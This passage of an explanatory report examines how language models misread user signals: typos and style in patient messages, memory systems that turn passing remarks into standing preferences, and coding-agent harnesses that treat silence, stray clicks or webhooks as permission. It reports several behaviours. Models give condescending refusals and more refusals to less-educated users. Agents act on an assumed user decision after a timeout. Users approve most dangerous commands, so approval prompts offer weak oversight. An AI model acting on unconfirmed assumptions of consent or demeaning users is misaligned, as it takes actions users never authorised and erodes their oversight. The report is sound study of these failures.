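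Three changes to a misspelled message could help tell these explanations apart. For each change, the table shows whether the typos' effect should remain if a given explanation is right.

| Change to the message | Broken fragments | Learned association | Inferred wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling, but add that the writer often misspells words | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |
| Keep the typos, but add that a faulty scanner caused them | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
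| Keep the typos, but have the writer say exactly what they want to know | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

The predictions depend on the model treating the added explanation as true and using it. More than one explanation may also apply to the same message. Gourabathina and colleagues didn't make these comparisons, but other experiments provide some of the missing evidence.

### How typos affect processing

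A language model receives text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and a misspelled word is often split into several unusual pieces. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect by misspelling one word in ten in several sets of test questions. On school mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3.5-9B got 84.5% right without the added typos, 70.6% when the typos came from hitting neighbouring keys, and 56.9% when they came from swapping letters.

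Fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect, leaving the score at 84.0%. They make a question longer and more hesitant, but they don't break up its words.

The odd fragments cause two problems. The model loses the identity of the word, and it gives the fragments too much weight when it combines information from different parts of the text. Zhu and colleagues tried repairing these problems separately and together inside four small models. Correcting only the weight given to the fragments made three models significantly worse, because they then gave the right weight to the wrong content. Restoring only the words' content clearly helped just one model. Repairing both problems recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

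In another test, researchers misspelled either a relevant part of a mathematics problem or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 percentage points when the typos were in the relevant part and by 2.5 when they were in the irrelevant sentence. Both kinds of typo suggest the same things about the writer, such as haste or poor spelling, so a learned association between typos and such traits should have done similar harm in both cases. In mathematics, at least, the errors seem to come from misreading the relevant words.

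Typos can also destroy information. If somebody types "21 days" instead of "12 days", neither a model nor a doctor can recover the right number from that phrase alone. When typos changed a number in a mathematics problem that models had previously solved, the models got it wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when the typos left the numbers intact. Patients' messages often contain numbers, such as a dose, a temperature or the days since an operation.

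A model can recognise a typo without attaching any meaning to it. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) added typos to 100 legal exam questions and found that three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate. One of them, GPT-4.1-nano, began several answers with "Likely a typo...", although its instructions were to give only the answer.

Correcting the spelling first can change the meaning of a message, as when "mild" is changed to "milk" for a man who wanted beer. Zhu and colleagues asked the small Llama 3.1 to correct the questions it was given before answering them. On questions about a passage of text, this lowered its accuracy from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. A much larger model made the corrections without this damage, but recovered the lost accuracy in only one of four conditions.

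The model first has to work out which word the patient meant by "dyas", so, as with "mild", neither a literal nor a pragmatic interpretation is enough.

### What the direction of errors reveals

Suppose a model tells 50 of 100 patients to stay at home and the other 50 to see a doctor. If adding typos only garbles the messages, about as many patients should switch in one direction as in the other. If the model treats typos as a sign of a trivial complaint, most of the switches should be towards staying at home. Switches mostly in that direction are therefore stronger evidence that the model is reading meaning into typos than switches in both directions, which any damage to the text could cause.

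Answers can shift consistently in one direction for other reasons. If the model originally sends 90 of 100 patients to a doctor, and garbling reverses one answer in ten at random, nine answers change from seeing a doctor to staying at home and only one changes the other way. Garbling can also shift answers in one direction if the model gives a standard answer, such as "see a doctor", whenever it can't interpret a message.

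By this test, lower case is the best candidate for over-reading in the patient-message study. It leaves most words whole, and 5.2 of the 6.0 extra points of changed advice were towards managing at home. Colourful language changed the advice more often, but almost equally in both directions. This is only weak evidence, because most of these figures have margins of error of around two points and the models' original advice may have been lopsided. Gourabathina and colleagues attributed their results to general brittleness "rather than consistent or directional effects of specific perturbations".

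### Inferring who is writing

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) provides better evidence of learned associations, because it kept the medical question the same and changed only the conversation before it. The researchers used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. After each conversation, they asked the same set of questions, including whether the user should seek medical attention for a particular symptom. A doctor had checked that the right answers didn't depend on the user's identity.

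The researchers tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, models from 2024 and 2025. Llama 3's answers to Black and White users showed a statistically detectable difference on just under half of the medical questions, but such differences can be small. On a separate set of questions about salaries, for example, the largest average gap between groups was just over $400.

Both models also tended to recommend medical attention more often to non-White users, except those of mixed ethnicity, than to White users, and less often to older people. Qwen3 recommended it significantly less often to non-binary users than to men. The medical questions were identical, so typos in them can't explain these patterns.

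The study doesn't isolate writing style, however. People from different groups may have discussed different subjects, and some may have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues left such statements in to measure bias in realistic conversations.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), by Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues, tested how a user's stated identity affects a model's answers when the writing style stays the same. Each question came after a short biography that varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. According to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all gave significantly less accurate answers to users described as less educated or as non-native English speakers, and the least accurate answers to users described as both.

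Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions when a biography described the user as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 43.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Misspelled words can't account for these differences, because the biographies stated the users' backgrounds. But the experiment doesn't show that the models would infer a lack of education from a misspelled message, and all three models tested are now old.

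### How newer models respond

Typos still affected more recent models. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, neighbouring-key typos reduced GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared typos with writing altered to resemble that of people who speak English as a second language. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 got 96.8% right with the original wording, 95.5% with light typos and 91.0% with heavy ones. The second-language style lowered accuracy more, to between 71.7% and 87.4%, depending on which first language it imitated.

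These results partly reflect changes in the content of the questions. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that only 60% to 73% of the second-language versions kept both the meaning and the key information, compared with 88% of the versions with light typos and 63% of those with heavy typos. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 treats second-language speakers unfairly, since a fluent reader might also have misunderstood some of the questions.

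The most recent medical test found almost no effect of style. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) rewrote 400 real hospital cases in six styles, including an anxious one, one with dialect words and one that imitated a patient with little education. Separate checks confirmed that every version kept the same medical facts. In the Chinese versions, GPT-6.2 Astra's diagnostic accuracy varied only between 97.9% and 99.1% from style to style. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 97.5% and 98.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon between 96.7% and 97.8%. The English results were equally stable.

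This is good evidence that the style of a complete record no longer has much effect on diagnosis by the best models. But the styles didn't include random typos, and a model can make the right diagnosis and still give different advice about how soon to see a doctor. Xia also compared the full replies, which included advice, and found them nearly as similar across styles as a model's repeated answers to the same case. However, that comparison measured overlap in wording, which would hardly change if "today" were replaced with "next week".

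The models also received all the facts at once. Xia notes that an earlier 2026 study by Omar and colleagues found that style did matter in conversations, where a patient's manner can change the follow-up questions. Someone who seems dismissive of a symptom might get fewer questions about it, and so might never mention a fact that would have changed the model's advice.

### When style is evidence

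Doctors sometimes pay attention to how a patient writes. Sudden confusion can be a sign of a stroke, low blood sugar or, especially in older people, an infection, and a confused person may write a confused message. A system that corrected every odd sentence and discarded the original could hide the most important symptom.

The slip rate here is how often people who aren't confused write garbled messages. Suppose that one message in 1,000 comes from someone who is acutely confused, and that 60% of such messages are garbled. If 5% of other messages are also garbled, the chance that the writer of a garbled message is confused is about 1.2%. But if the patient garbles only 0.2% of their messages when not confused, the chance is about 23%.

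A clinician who knows the patient can notice a change in their writing. The clinician might telephone, ask the patient what day it is, or speak to somebody who is with them, rather than diagnose confusion from the spelling alone. These checks do little harm if the patient was only typing on a bus. A chatbot can also ask a question, but it would need a record of the patient's earlier messages to know that the writing is unusual for them.

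A patient's style can also help a clinician interpret the symptoms they describe. *BayesBench* (2026) tested models on this with simulated patients, some of whom exaggerated their symptoms out of anxiety while others played them down. The models could identify a patient's style, but didn't reliably use it to correct their estimates of urgency. Such corrections are also risky, because anxious patients can be seriously ill, and a model that discounts dramatic language too heavily will send some of them home.

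*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness in their own words. As a remedy, it tested an instruction telling the model to "Ignore how the patient describes their symptoms" and concentrate on the clinical facts. A model that followed this instruction would be less likely to dismiss a patient for sounding dramatic, but it might also miss signs that a patient is confused.

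## Passing remarks stored as lasting preferences

A chatbot needs a record of how a patient normally writes to tell that a garbled message is unusual for them. Many assistants now keep such records of their users, called memory, mainly so that people don't have to repeat themselves. But memory also lets an assistant apply a remark outside the conversation in which it was made. Suppose a woman about to go for a run asks for music with a strong beat. A week later she asks for something to help her fall asleep, and the assistant suggests drum music because it stored her earlier request as a lasting preference.

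### How a remark becomes a memory

Products differ in the details, but a common design has four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes short facts about the user, such as "likes music with a strong beat".
2. The system converts each fact into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and stores it. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. When the user makes a new request, the system converts that too and retrieves the stored facts closest to it.
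4. The system places these facts beside the request, and the model reads both before it answers.

Mem0, a commercial memory system that Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested in *PersonaMem-v3*, works roughly this way.

The woman's remark becomes a standing preference at the first step, because the stored fact leaves out the run. The third step compares subjects, and music for sleeping is close in subject to music with a beat. By the fourth step, the model has no way to know that she was talking about one afternoon. Her remark was a signal about that afternoon's music but at most a symptom of what she wants at other times, so treating it as a general preference is over-reading.

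Users seldom ask an assistant to store a memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own initiative. It had based 84% directly on what the user had said, so most were faithful to the conversation, but that doesn't establish that the user meant the remark to last.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, let the model write notes that users could read and delete. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second kind, which kept a detailed summary drawn from all of a user's past chats and inserted it into every new one, whatever the subject.

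### The sign in the dog picture

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a photograph of his dog soon after that change and asking it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The new picture also contained a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he is based. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting of the photograph and that he had mentioned being there before. He told it to remove the sign, and it did.

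A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable, but the town's name is unlikely to have come from the photograph alone. The summary listed the town, which Willison had mentioned repeatedly when discussing restaurants, local elections and pelicans. So the memory was accurate and well supported, but ChatGPT was wrong to use it in a request that had nothing to do with where he lived.

Other entries came closer to turning passing remarks into preferences. ChatGPT had recorded that Willison was "an avid birdwatcher", partly because of jokes and made-up stories about pelicans. He said he had other interests, though he thought the summary showed fairly good judgement overall.

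The sign was harmless and easy to remove, but memory can also affect an answer without the user noticing. Willison had asked ChatGPT to guess where a photograph was taken, then realised that its memory already included his town from earlier chats, and had to repeat the experiment. He found that Anthropic's Claude searched past chats in visible steps, so users could see when it consulted them. In August 2025 OpenAI added an option to confine memory to a single project, which lets people keep casual remarks from other chats out of their work.

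### Ignore, Support or Dominate

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a test called RPEval to measure how well models judge whether a stored preference applies. Each item pairs a preference with a request and has one of three labels:

| Label | What the assistant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Answer without using the preference | The user likes blue and wants a reading list |
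| Support | Use the preference, but general suggestions are also welcome | The user likes spicy food and wants a restaurant |
| Dominate | Follow the preference strictly | The user is vegetarian and is ordering food |

The researchers wrote 20 everyday scenarios, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 expanded to 100. GPT-4.1 then wrote about 800 short requests. For each request and label, it invented preferences that would make the label correct. It also revised and graded the results, and the researchers kept only the 8,255 that received full marks.

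For the final test set, two people labelled each of about 1,000 items without seeing GPT-4.1's answer. Anyone who disagreed with GPT-4.1 then read its reasoning, and the item was kept only if everyone who had disagreed admitted a mistake. Initial agreement was 91.9%. The second review kept another 4.4% of the items and removed 3.8%, leaving 953. The procedure excluded debatable items but could never correct GPT-4.1's labels, so people and GPT-4.1 agree on every remaining item.

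Four models, prompted to consider whether the preference applied, then chose a label for each item. The table shows how often the models and the human annotators were right.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

All these figures are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that each is based on about 50 items rather than the full test set. The gap between people and models on irrelevant preferences is too large for the small sample to matter, but smaller differences between models are uncertain.

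How much these errors would affect users depends on how often a stored preference is irrelevant. In the full test set, 691 of the 953 preferences were irrelevant. With that mix, GPT-5 would be right only 28% of the time, based on its scores, while an assistant that ignored every preference would be right 73% of the time. Nobody knows the mix in ordinary use, and some errors are more serious than others. Giving a vegetarian steak is worse than making an unwanted reference to spicy food.

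The task became harder when one request came with several preferences. People labelled all of them correctly 73% of the time, but no model did so more than 6% of the time.

Some of the written replies were worse than irrelevant. When a user who liked challenging routes asked for a weekend drive suitable for a family with children, GPT-4.1 suggested three kilometres of unpaved gravel road and a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall.

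### Three levels of assistant

Feng and colleagues describe three ways an assistant could use memory. The formulas below are slightly simplified and give the probability of each possible intent, meaning what the user wants. At level 0, the assistant ignores memory and matches the request to the most likely intent:

$$P_0(\text{intent} \mid \text{request}) \propto \text{match}(\text{request, intent}) \times P(\text{intent})$$

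At level 1, which they call literal, it puts every retrieved memory beside the request and matches the intent to both:

$$P_1(\text{intent} \mid \text{request, memories}) \propto \text{match}(\text{request, memories, intent}) \times P(\text{intent} \mid \text{memories})$$

At level 2, which they call pragmatic, it asks how likely a user with these memories and this intent would be to phrase the request this way:

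$$P_2(\text{intent} \mid \text{request, memories}) \propto P(\text{request} \mid \text{intent, memories}) \times P(\text{intent} \mid \text{memories})$$

Level 2 has the same form as the pragmatic listener in the rational speech act model. "Literal" has a different meaning here than in the rest of this report, where a literal interpretation takes a request at face value. A request for something to fall asleep to, for example, doesn't mention drums. Level 0 is closer to this meaning than level 1 is, so the failures of level 1 are not evidence against the literal robot's robustness.

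### How the user would have put it

RP-Reasoner is Feng and colleagues' attempt at a level 2 assistant. Someone who wanted to fall asleep to drums would probably say so, because the wish is unusual. A request for sleep music that doesn't mention drums is therefore evidence that the user's preference for a strong beat doesn't apply.

RP-Reasoner asks a language model to rank the intents Ignore, Support and Dominate twice. The first ranking compares the actual request with the one the user would ideally have made under each intent. The second orders the intents by how plausible each is for someone with this preference. RP-Reasoner adds the two ranks and chooses the intent with the lowest total. If the first ranking puts Ignore ahead of Support and the second reverses them, with Dominate last in both, the totals are 3, 3 and 6, and the system picks one of the first two at random. Ties for first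 place occur in two of the six ways the rankings can combine, partly because ranks don't record how much more likely one intent is than another.

The method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on irrelevant preferences from 28% to 70%, and GPT-5's from 12% to 50%. Average accuracy across the three labels rose from 53% to 77% for GPT-4.1 and from 51% to 76% for GPT-5. However, GPT-4.1 recognised fewer of the preferences it had to follow, 90% instead of 96%, and the small Qwen model's score on Support fell from 84% to 52%.

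When models wrote replies with several preferences in memory, RP-Reasoner raised the share of replies that handled every preference correctly to 24.0%, from 6.7% with the best alternative prompt. The paper reports this as a 258% improvement. RP-Reasoner was much better at discarding a whole set of memories than at picking out the useful ones, and nearly all the gain came from requests for which every stored preference was irrelevant. On those requests, GPT-4.1 went from 0% to 63%, but it stayed at 1% when some of the preferences mattered.

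The researchers also report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of the failures they had collected from a commercial assistant. Its gain over an ordinary prompt was smaller, because the ordinary prompt already handled every preference correctly in 48% of these cases, compared with 73% for RP-Reasoner.

The method assumes that people choose their words with the stored preference in mind. A vegetarian who trusts the assistant to remember her diet may just ask for "dinner ideas". She may use the same words when cooking for guests who eat meat, and the assistant can't tell from the wording which situation it is.

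### Whether more capable models do worse

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they attend more closely to everything in their input. The evidence is weak. In the multiple-choice test, the smallest model had the lowest score of the four, at 6%. Scores did fall from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but these models differ in much more than capability.

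The written replies fit the claim better with two of the prompts, where the small Qwen model correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 38% and 46% of the time and no other model exceeded 8%. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen fell to 2% and the others to zero. GPT-4.1 also wrote the test items and judged the replies, so its biases may have affected the results, although its severity ratings agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

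*PersonaMem-v3* has results for two models from one company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three of five tests of restraint and lower on the other two.

### Why irrelevant memories affect the reply

The problem begins with what the memory system retrieves. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions about 20 users. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26% to 61%. Part of this drop was inevitable, since a model without memory has no irrelevant memories to mention. But memory also made models more likely to accept a user's factual errors. With the simplest memory system, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these errors fell from 81 to 39.

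The memory systems retrieved stored facts even when a question had nothing to do with them. Most of these facts had low similarity to the question, so a minimum similarity threshold would have excluded many. The threshold wouldn't have helped with questions that only sounded related to the user's interests, because the facts that one system retrieved for them had an average similarity of around 80%. When Feng and colleagues used similarity alone to assign their three labels, they were right 36% of the time, barely better than guessing.

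The models then gave the retrieved facts too much weight. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each part of the text as it writes. After adjusting for length, the retrieved facts received more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is an imperfect guide to what caused a reply, but the result fits the models' tendency to work stored facts into unrelated answers.

Hu and colleagues tried five remedies, such as telling the model to check each memory's relevance or condensing the memories first. The largest improvements, of up to 20%, tended to come with drops of up to 8.5% on a separate test of recall.

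### The same request in different circumstances

A preference can be relevant to a request and still not apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Each pair has the same stored preference and request, and only the circumstances differ. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. He has plenty of credit on his wristband in the first situation, but only enough for the self-service urn in the second.

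Models first chose among four prepared replies, and then wrote their own. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable replies in both | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

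Claude Opus 5 chose the right coffee both times when it picked from the prepared replies. But when it wrote its own reply, it told the user who had little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The prepared replies may have helped by showing the model that it could set the preference aside.

The paired design exposes an error that a relevance test would miss. When Lu and colleagues had a classifier judge from the preference and the request alone, it recommended using the preference in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. Giving the models a stricter instruction helped somewhat, raising GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 17.9% to 26.8%.

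The low scores for written replies partly reflect strict marking. Another language model graded the replies, and a reply failed if it used the preference, even implicitly, when the circumstances ruled it out. The researchers also excluded replies that offered one suggestion with the preference and one without, though a user might find such a reply useful. The coffee example is debatable, since someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait.

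### Longer histories and real users

The users in *PersonaMem-v3* have much longer histories. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 turn more than a million anonymised social media interactions into the posts, chats and calendars of 200 simulated people. They tested each model with the full history, a short profile the model had written, or a search tool.

Recent models showed fairly good restraint on general questions that needed no personal information, scoring between 75% and 87%. They did worse when the history contained something sensitive that they should not have brought up, such as a bereavement or a divorce. Those scores ranged from 38% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

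On three tests of restraint, replacing the full history with a written profile lowered GPT-5.5's average from 75.4% to 71.0% but raised Gemini's from 57.0% to 69.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats anything in a profile as safe to use, while Gemini treats it more as background.

They also tested what happened after a temporary interest, such as planning a cruise, had ended. With Mem0, GPT-5.5 still relied on the expired interest in 51.4% of cases, compared with 25.7% when it used its own written profile. Mem0 dates its facts, but an outdated fact can still match the subject of a request.

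These tests all use invented people or details, but for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with their stored memories and one without. With an ordinary prompt, they preferred the reply with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and otherwise had no preference. A prompt that encouraged the model to use memory wherever possible changed these figures to 34.6% and 49.3%. With a prompt to use memory only when it would clearly help, they preferred the reply with memory slightly more often, at 43.3% against 40.6%.

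The researchers selected queries for which memory changed the reply substantially, so the figures don't represent everyday use. In those cases, memory seems about as likely to make a reply worse as to improve it. Language models judging the same replies favoured memory much more often than the users did, so a company that relies on automatic judges may personalise its assistant's replies too much.

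### Forgetting what the user wanted remembered

One way to avoid storing passing remarks is to wait for repetition. Jiang and colleagues did this when they built their simulated users. An explicit action such as a like added one point to a preference, and implicit evidence such as lingering on a post added half a point. A long-term preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term one needed only 3. Under this rule, the woman's request for a strong beat would not become a lasting preference.

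The rule suits behaviour on social media, where a single like or skipped post reveals little, but applying it to deliberate statements would be dangerous. Somebody who tells an assistant about a nut allergy shouldn't have to say it 20 times, and an assistant that misses it is reading too little into what the person said.

In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a user who disliked films longer than two hours asked for highly rated ones. The Qwen model recommended three, all longer than two hours by its own figures. Models rarely failed to apply a relevant preference in RPEval, but the test gives them that preference directly. A real memory system may fail to store or retrieve it.

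Short profiles lose information as models rewrite them. In *PersonaMem-v3*, 63% of the facts survived when GPT-5.5's profile could hold 2,048 tokens, and 91% survived at 8,192. When GPT-5.5 used a profile instead of the full history, its success rate at finding something the user only vaguely remembered fell from 48.8% to 6.2%. Missing information accounted for 22% of the failures with written profiles and 23% with Mem0. Keeping the full history didn't solve the problem either, because 18% of failures then came from overlooking evidence in it.

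A memory could also keep the circumstances of a remark with its content. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each claim about a user with the evidence for it, its scope and its current status. The woman's preference could then apply only to running, and the allergy to every meal. *HabitusMem* did better than the other compact memories in one of its tests, but it had trouble with preferences that users had taken back.

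## Silence, questions and remarks taken as permission by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools on a programmer's computer to read and edit files, run commands and send data over the network. If it misjudges what its user wants, it may do damage that is hard to undo, such as deleting a week's work. The software around the model, called a harness, passes the user's messages to the model, runs the tools and asks the user for approval. Misunderstandings can arise when the harness turns what the user does into text, or when the model interprets that text.

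According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, stops for the user in two situations. It asks permission to use certain tools, for example to delete files. It also asks clarifying questions, such as which database a new project should use, and offers a few possible answers.

### The 60-second timer

On 1 July 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code. If a user didn't answer a clarifying question within 60 seconds, the harness now closed the question and told the model to carry on. The release notes didn't mention the change. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, reconstructed what followed:

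1. Early on 2 July, a user named Aleksey Nogin reported the new behaviour as a bug.
2. Within an hour, another user had posted an undocumented setting that controlled the delay.
3. Later that day Anthropic released version 2.1.199, with 24 entries in its notes and still nothing about the timer.
4. On 3 July, about 38 hours after Nogin's report, version 2.1.200 made waiting the default again.

The report eventually drew 143 comments and 384 thumbs-up. Alders had Claude Code research this timeline and marked that part of the article as the model's work. But Anthropic's release notes confirm the reversal, stating that question dialogs "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users can opt in to a timeout.

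The nocode.tech opinion piece *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* gives more details from Alders's analysis. The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so the question looked like any other for the first 40. If the user had answered only some parts of a question, the harness submitted the unfinished answer and the model guessed the rest.

That piece's headline is misleading because the timer never applied to permission requests. But some users had switched those requests off or approved whole classes of commands in advance. For them, a question such as "staging or production?" could be the last check before the agent changed a live system.

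Thariq, the Anthropic developer who made the change, apologised in a Hacker News discussion of Alders's article. He said he had been trying to help users who complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long-running jobs. He said feedback within the company had been good, but agreed that the timer should have been optional and included in the release notes. He had never intended the question tool as a safety gate, but realised that some users had come to rely on it as one.

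### What a minute of silence is evidence of

People fail to answer for many reasons. One user in the Hacker News discussion was looking up the answer in product documentation on a second monitor, and turned back to find that the agent had moved on. *make claude code wait for your answer again* describes its author spending more than a minute choosing lunch. Alders pointed out that someone who runs several agents may get two questions in the same minute.

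Suppose, for illustration, that users are content to let the agent decide 30% of its questions. They leave 90% of these unanswered for a minute, but also 50% of the questions they want to decide themselves. A minute of silence then raises the probability that the user is content to let the agent decide from 30% to only 44%. The 30% figure would be higher for people who routinely leave agents running for hours. If Anthropic's staff work this way more than its customers do, that could explain why the timer seemed reasonable inside the company.

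Silence can also be a signal if both sides know what it means. Most users of version 2.1.198 didn't know about the timer, so they can't have meant anything by letting it run out. Interpreting their silence literally, as no answer, would have served them better.

The optional timeout is different because a user who sets it to five minutes has chosen in advance how the harness should treat five minutes of silence, even if they are sometimes still thinking when the time runs out. Claude Code reads this setting only from the user's personal settings file, so a colleague can't turn it on for everyone through a shared project.

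The optional version can still treat an option as the user's decision when they selected it while comparing it with the others. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), when the time runs out the harness takes whichever option the user has selected at that moment, or none, rather than the one labelled "Recommended".

### What the harness reported and what the model concluded

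The harness sent the model a message that began "No response after 60s — the user may be away from keyboard" and continued with an instruction to proceed on its best judgment. The message was accurate about the silence and suitably cautious in explaining it. In a session that Alders reproduced, the model then wrote "The user stepped away." This was over-reading because it stated a possibility as a fact, when the user could have been sitting at the desk.

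This mistake probably made little difference. The model went ahead because the harness's instructions were to do so, and they would have been the same if the model had described the user as possibly still reading. Anthropic's developers had already decided that silence would count as permission. A more cautious model might have used its best judgment to work on something that didn't depend on the answer, but only by interpreting the instructions rather freely.

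The harness of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sometimes gave its models the false information that a user had skipped a question. *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (Baillie, 2026), a user report from April 2026, says that questions sometimes closed by themselves. The agent then received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", the same message Cursor sent when a user did press "Skip".

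Baillie left eight sets of questions unanswered and recorded when the skip message arrived. The delays ranged from 18 minutes to more than three hours, and an earlier one had been only 44 seconds. The same kind of question could take 18 minutes once and over two hours the next time, so a simple timer could not explain the delays. Cursor's staff found the cause in the connection between the editor and the company's servers. When the connection was idle for too long, it dropped, the unanswered question came back empty, and the harness treated the empty result as a skip by the user.

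The model can hardly be blamed for taking the incorrect message literally. A better model would have had the same information, but a separate message for a lost connection would have let even a mediocre model tell the difference.

In at least one case, the message went out while Baillie was typing an answer. The harness thus treated a network fault as the user's decision and discarded the answer in progress. A second report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, describes three tests from June 2026 in which the user left the questions untouched, typed part of an answer, or selected an option without pressing "Continue". All three ended with the claim that the user had skipped the questions.

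Baillie's workaround was a standing rule that the agent should ignore any message about skipped questions, ask again in plain text and end its turn. This worked, but it would also make the agent repeat questions the user had deliberately skipped. From version 3.10, Cursor keeps the question open when the connection drops. The company didn't add a separate message for timeouts because a skip could no longer appear without the user's action.

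Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, explains that a question from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may include an optional field with a time limit. When the time runs out, the program displaying the question may close it without an answer. Mercer's first remedy for users who dislike this is a standing instruction telling Codex to leave the field out, which suggests that the model itself adds the limit when it asks. A model could sensibly set a limit on a question about the colour of a button and none on a question about deleting a database. But the user would still have to know about the limit before silence could count as agreement.

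### Input that nobody typed

A harness also has to distinguish a person's input from automated input. Claude Code can receive scheduled tasks and webhooks (messages one program automatically sends another when something happens). In one set of release notes, Anthropic reported fixing a fault that made the harness treat these deliveries as keyboard input. After the fix, the deliveries could "no longer approve a pending action" in auto mode, a setting that reduces how often the agent asks for permission.

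When a message arrives on schedule, the user has done nothing at that moment, so the message isn't incidental behaviour by the user. Knowing how often users slip or how they type would therefore not help. The harness has to record where each input came from and keep that label attached when it passes the input on.

Mouse clicks come from the user, but they may be meant for a different program. Anthropic added clickable menus, including permission requests, for when Claude Code fills its terminal window. Many people click on a window just to make it active before typing. Several users in the Hacker News discussion complained that Claude Code had treated such clicks as answers, and one reported an approval from a click "nowhere near the question". These clicks resemble accidental taps on mobile ads, but they can also run a command.

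Other software can also answer for the user. Programmers can attach small scripts, called hooks, that run before or after the agent uses a tool. Anthropic stated in later release notes that, in cloud sessions of its Cowork product, a hook that runs after a tool can no longer replace the user's answer to a question, so the model now receives the original answer.

### Approval by habit

Users click to approve most permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93%. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on an Anthropic announcement of August 2026, gives a later figure of 97%, but reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval.

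Most requests are for harmless actions such as running a test, and a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people have stopped reading. Users can evidently say no, since they reject many plans. But they may reject a plan because they want it improved, so neither the approval rate for requests nor the rejection rate for plans measures attention.

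Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do programming tasks with Claude Code. As Willison describes, the researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

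The testers meant to press the button, but the click didn't show that they had read the command and wanted it to run. If none of them would have wanted it to run, the slip rate of an approving click was 86%.

Suppose that one request in 100 is for something the user wouldn't want, and that users approve 86% of these requests and 97% of the rest. Then 0.9% of approved requests are still unwanted, so asking for approval has reduced the share by only about a tenth. After 50 requests, testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the share would barely fall.

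Real users may refuse such commands more often than the testers, who were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. Some testers may also have assumed that the company wouldn't let them break anything. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests. But even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of the commands.

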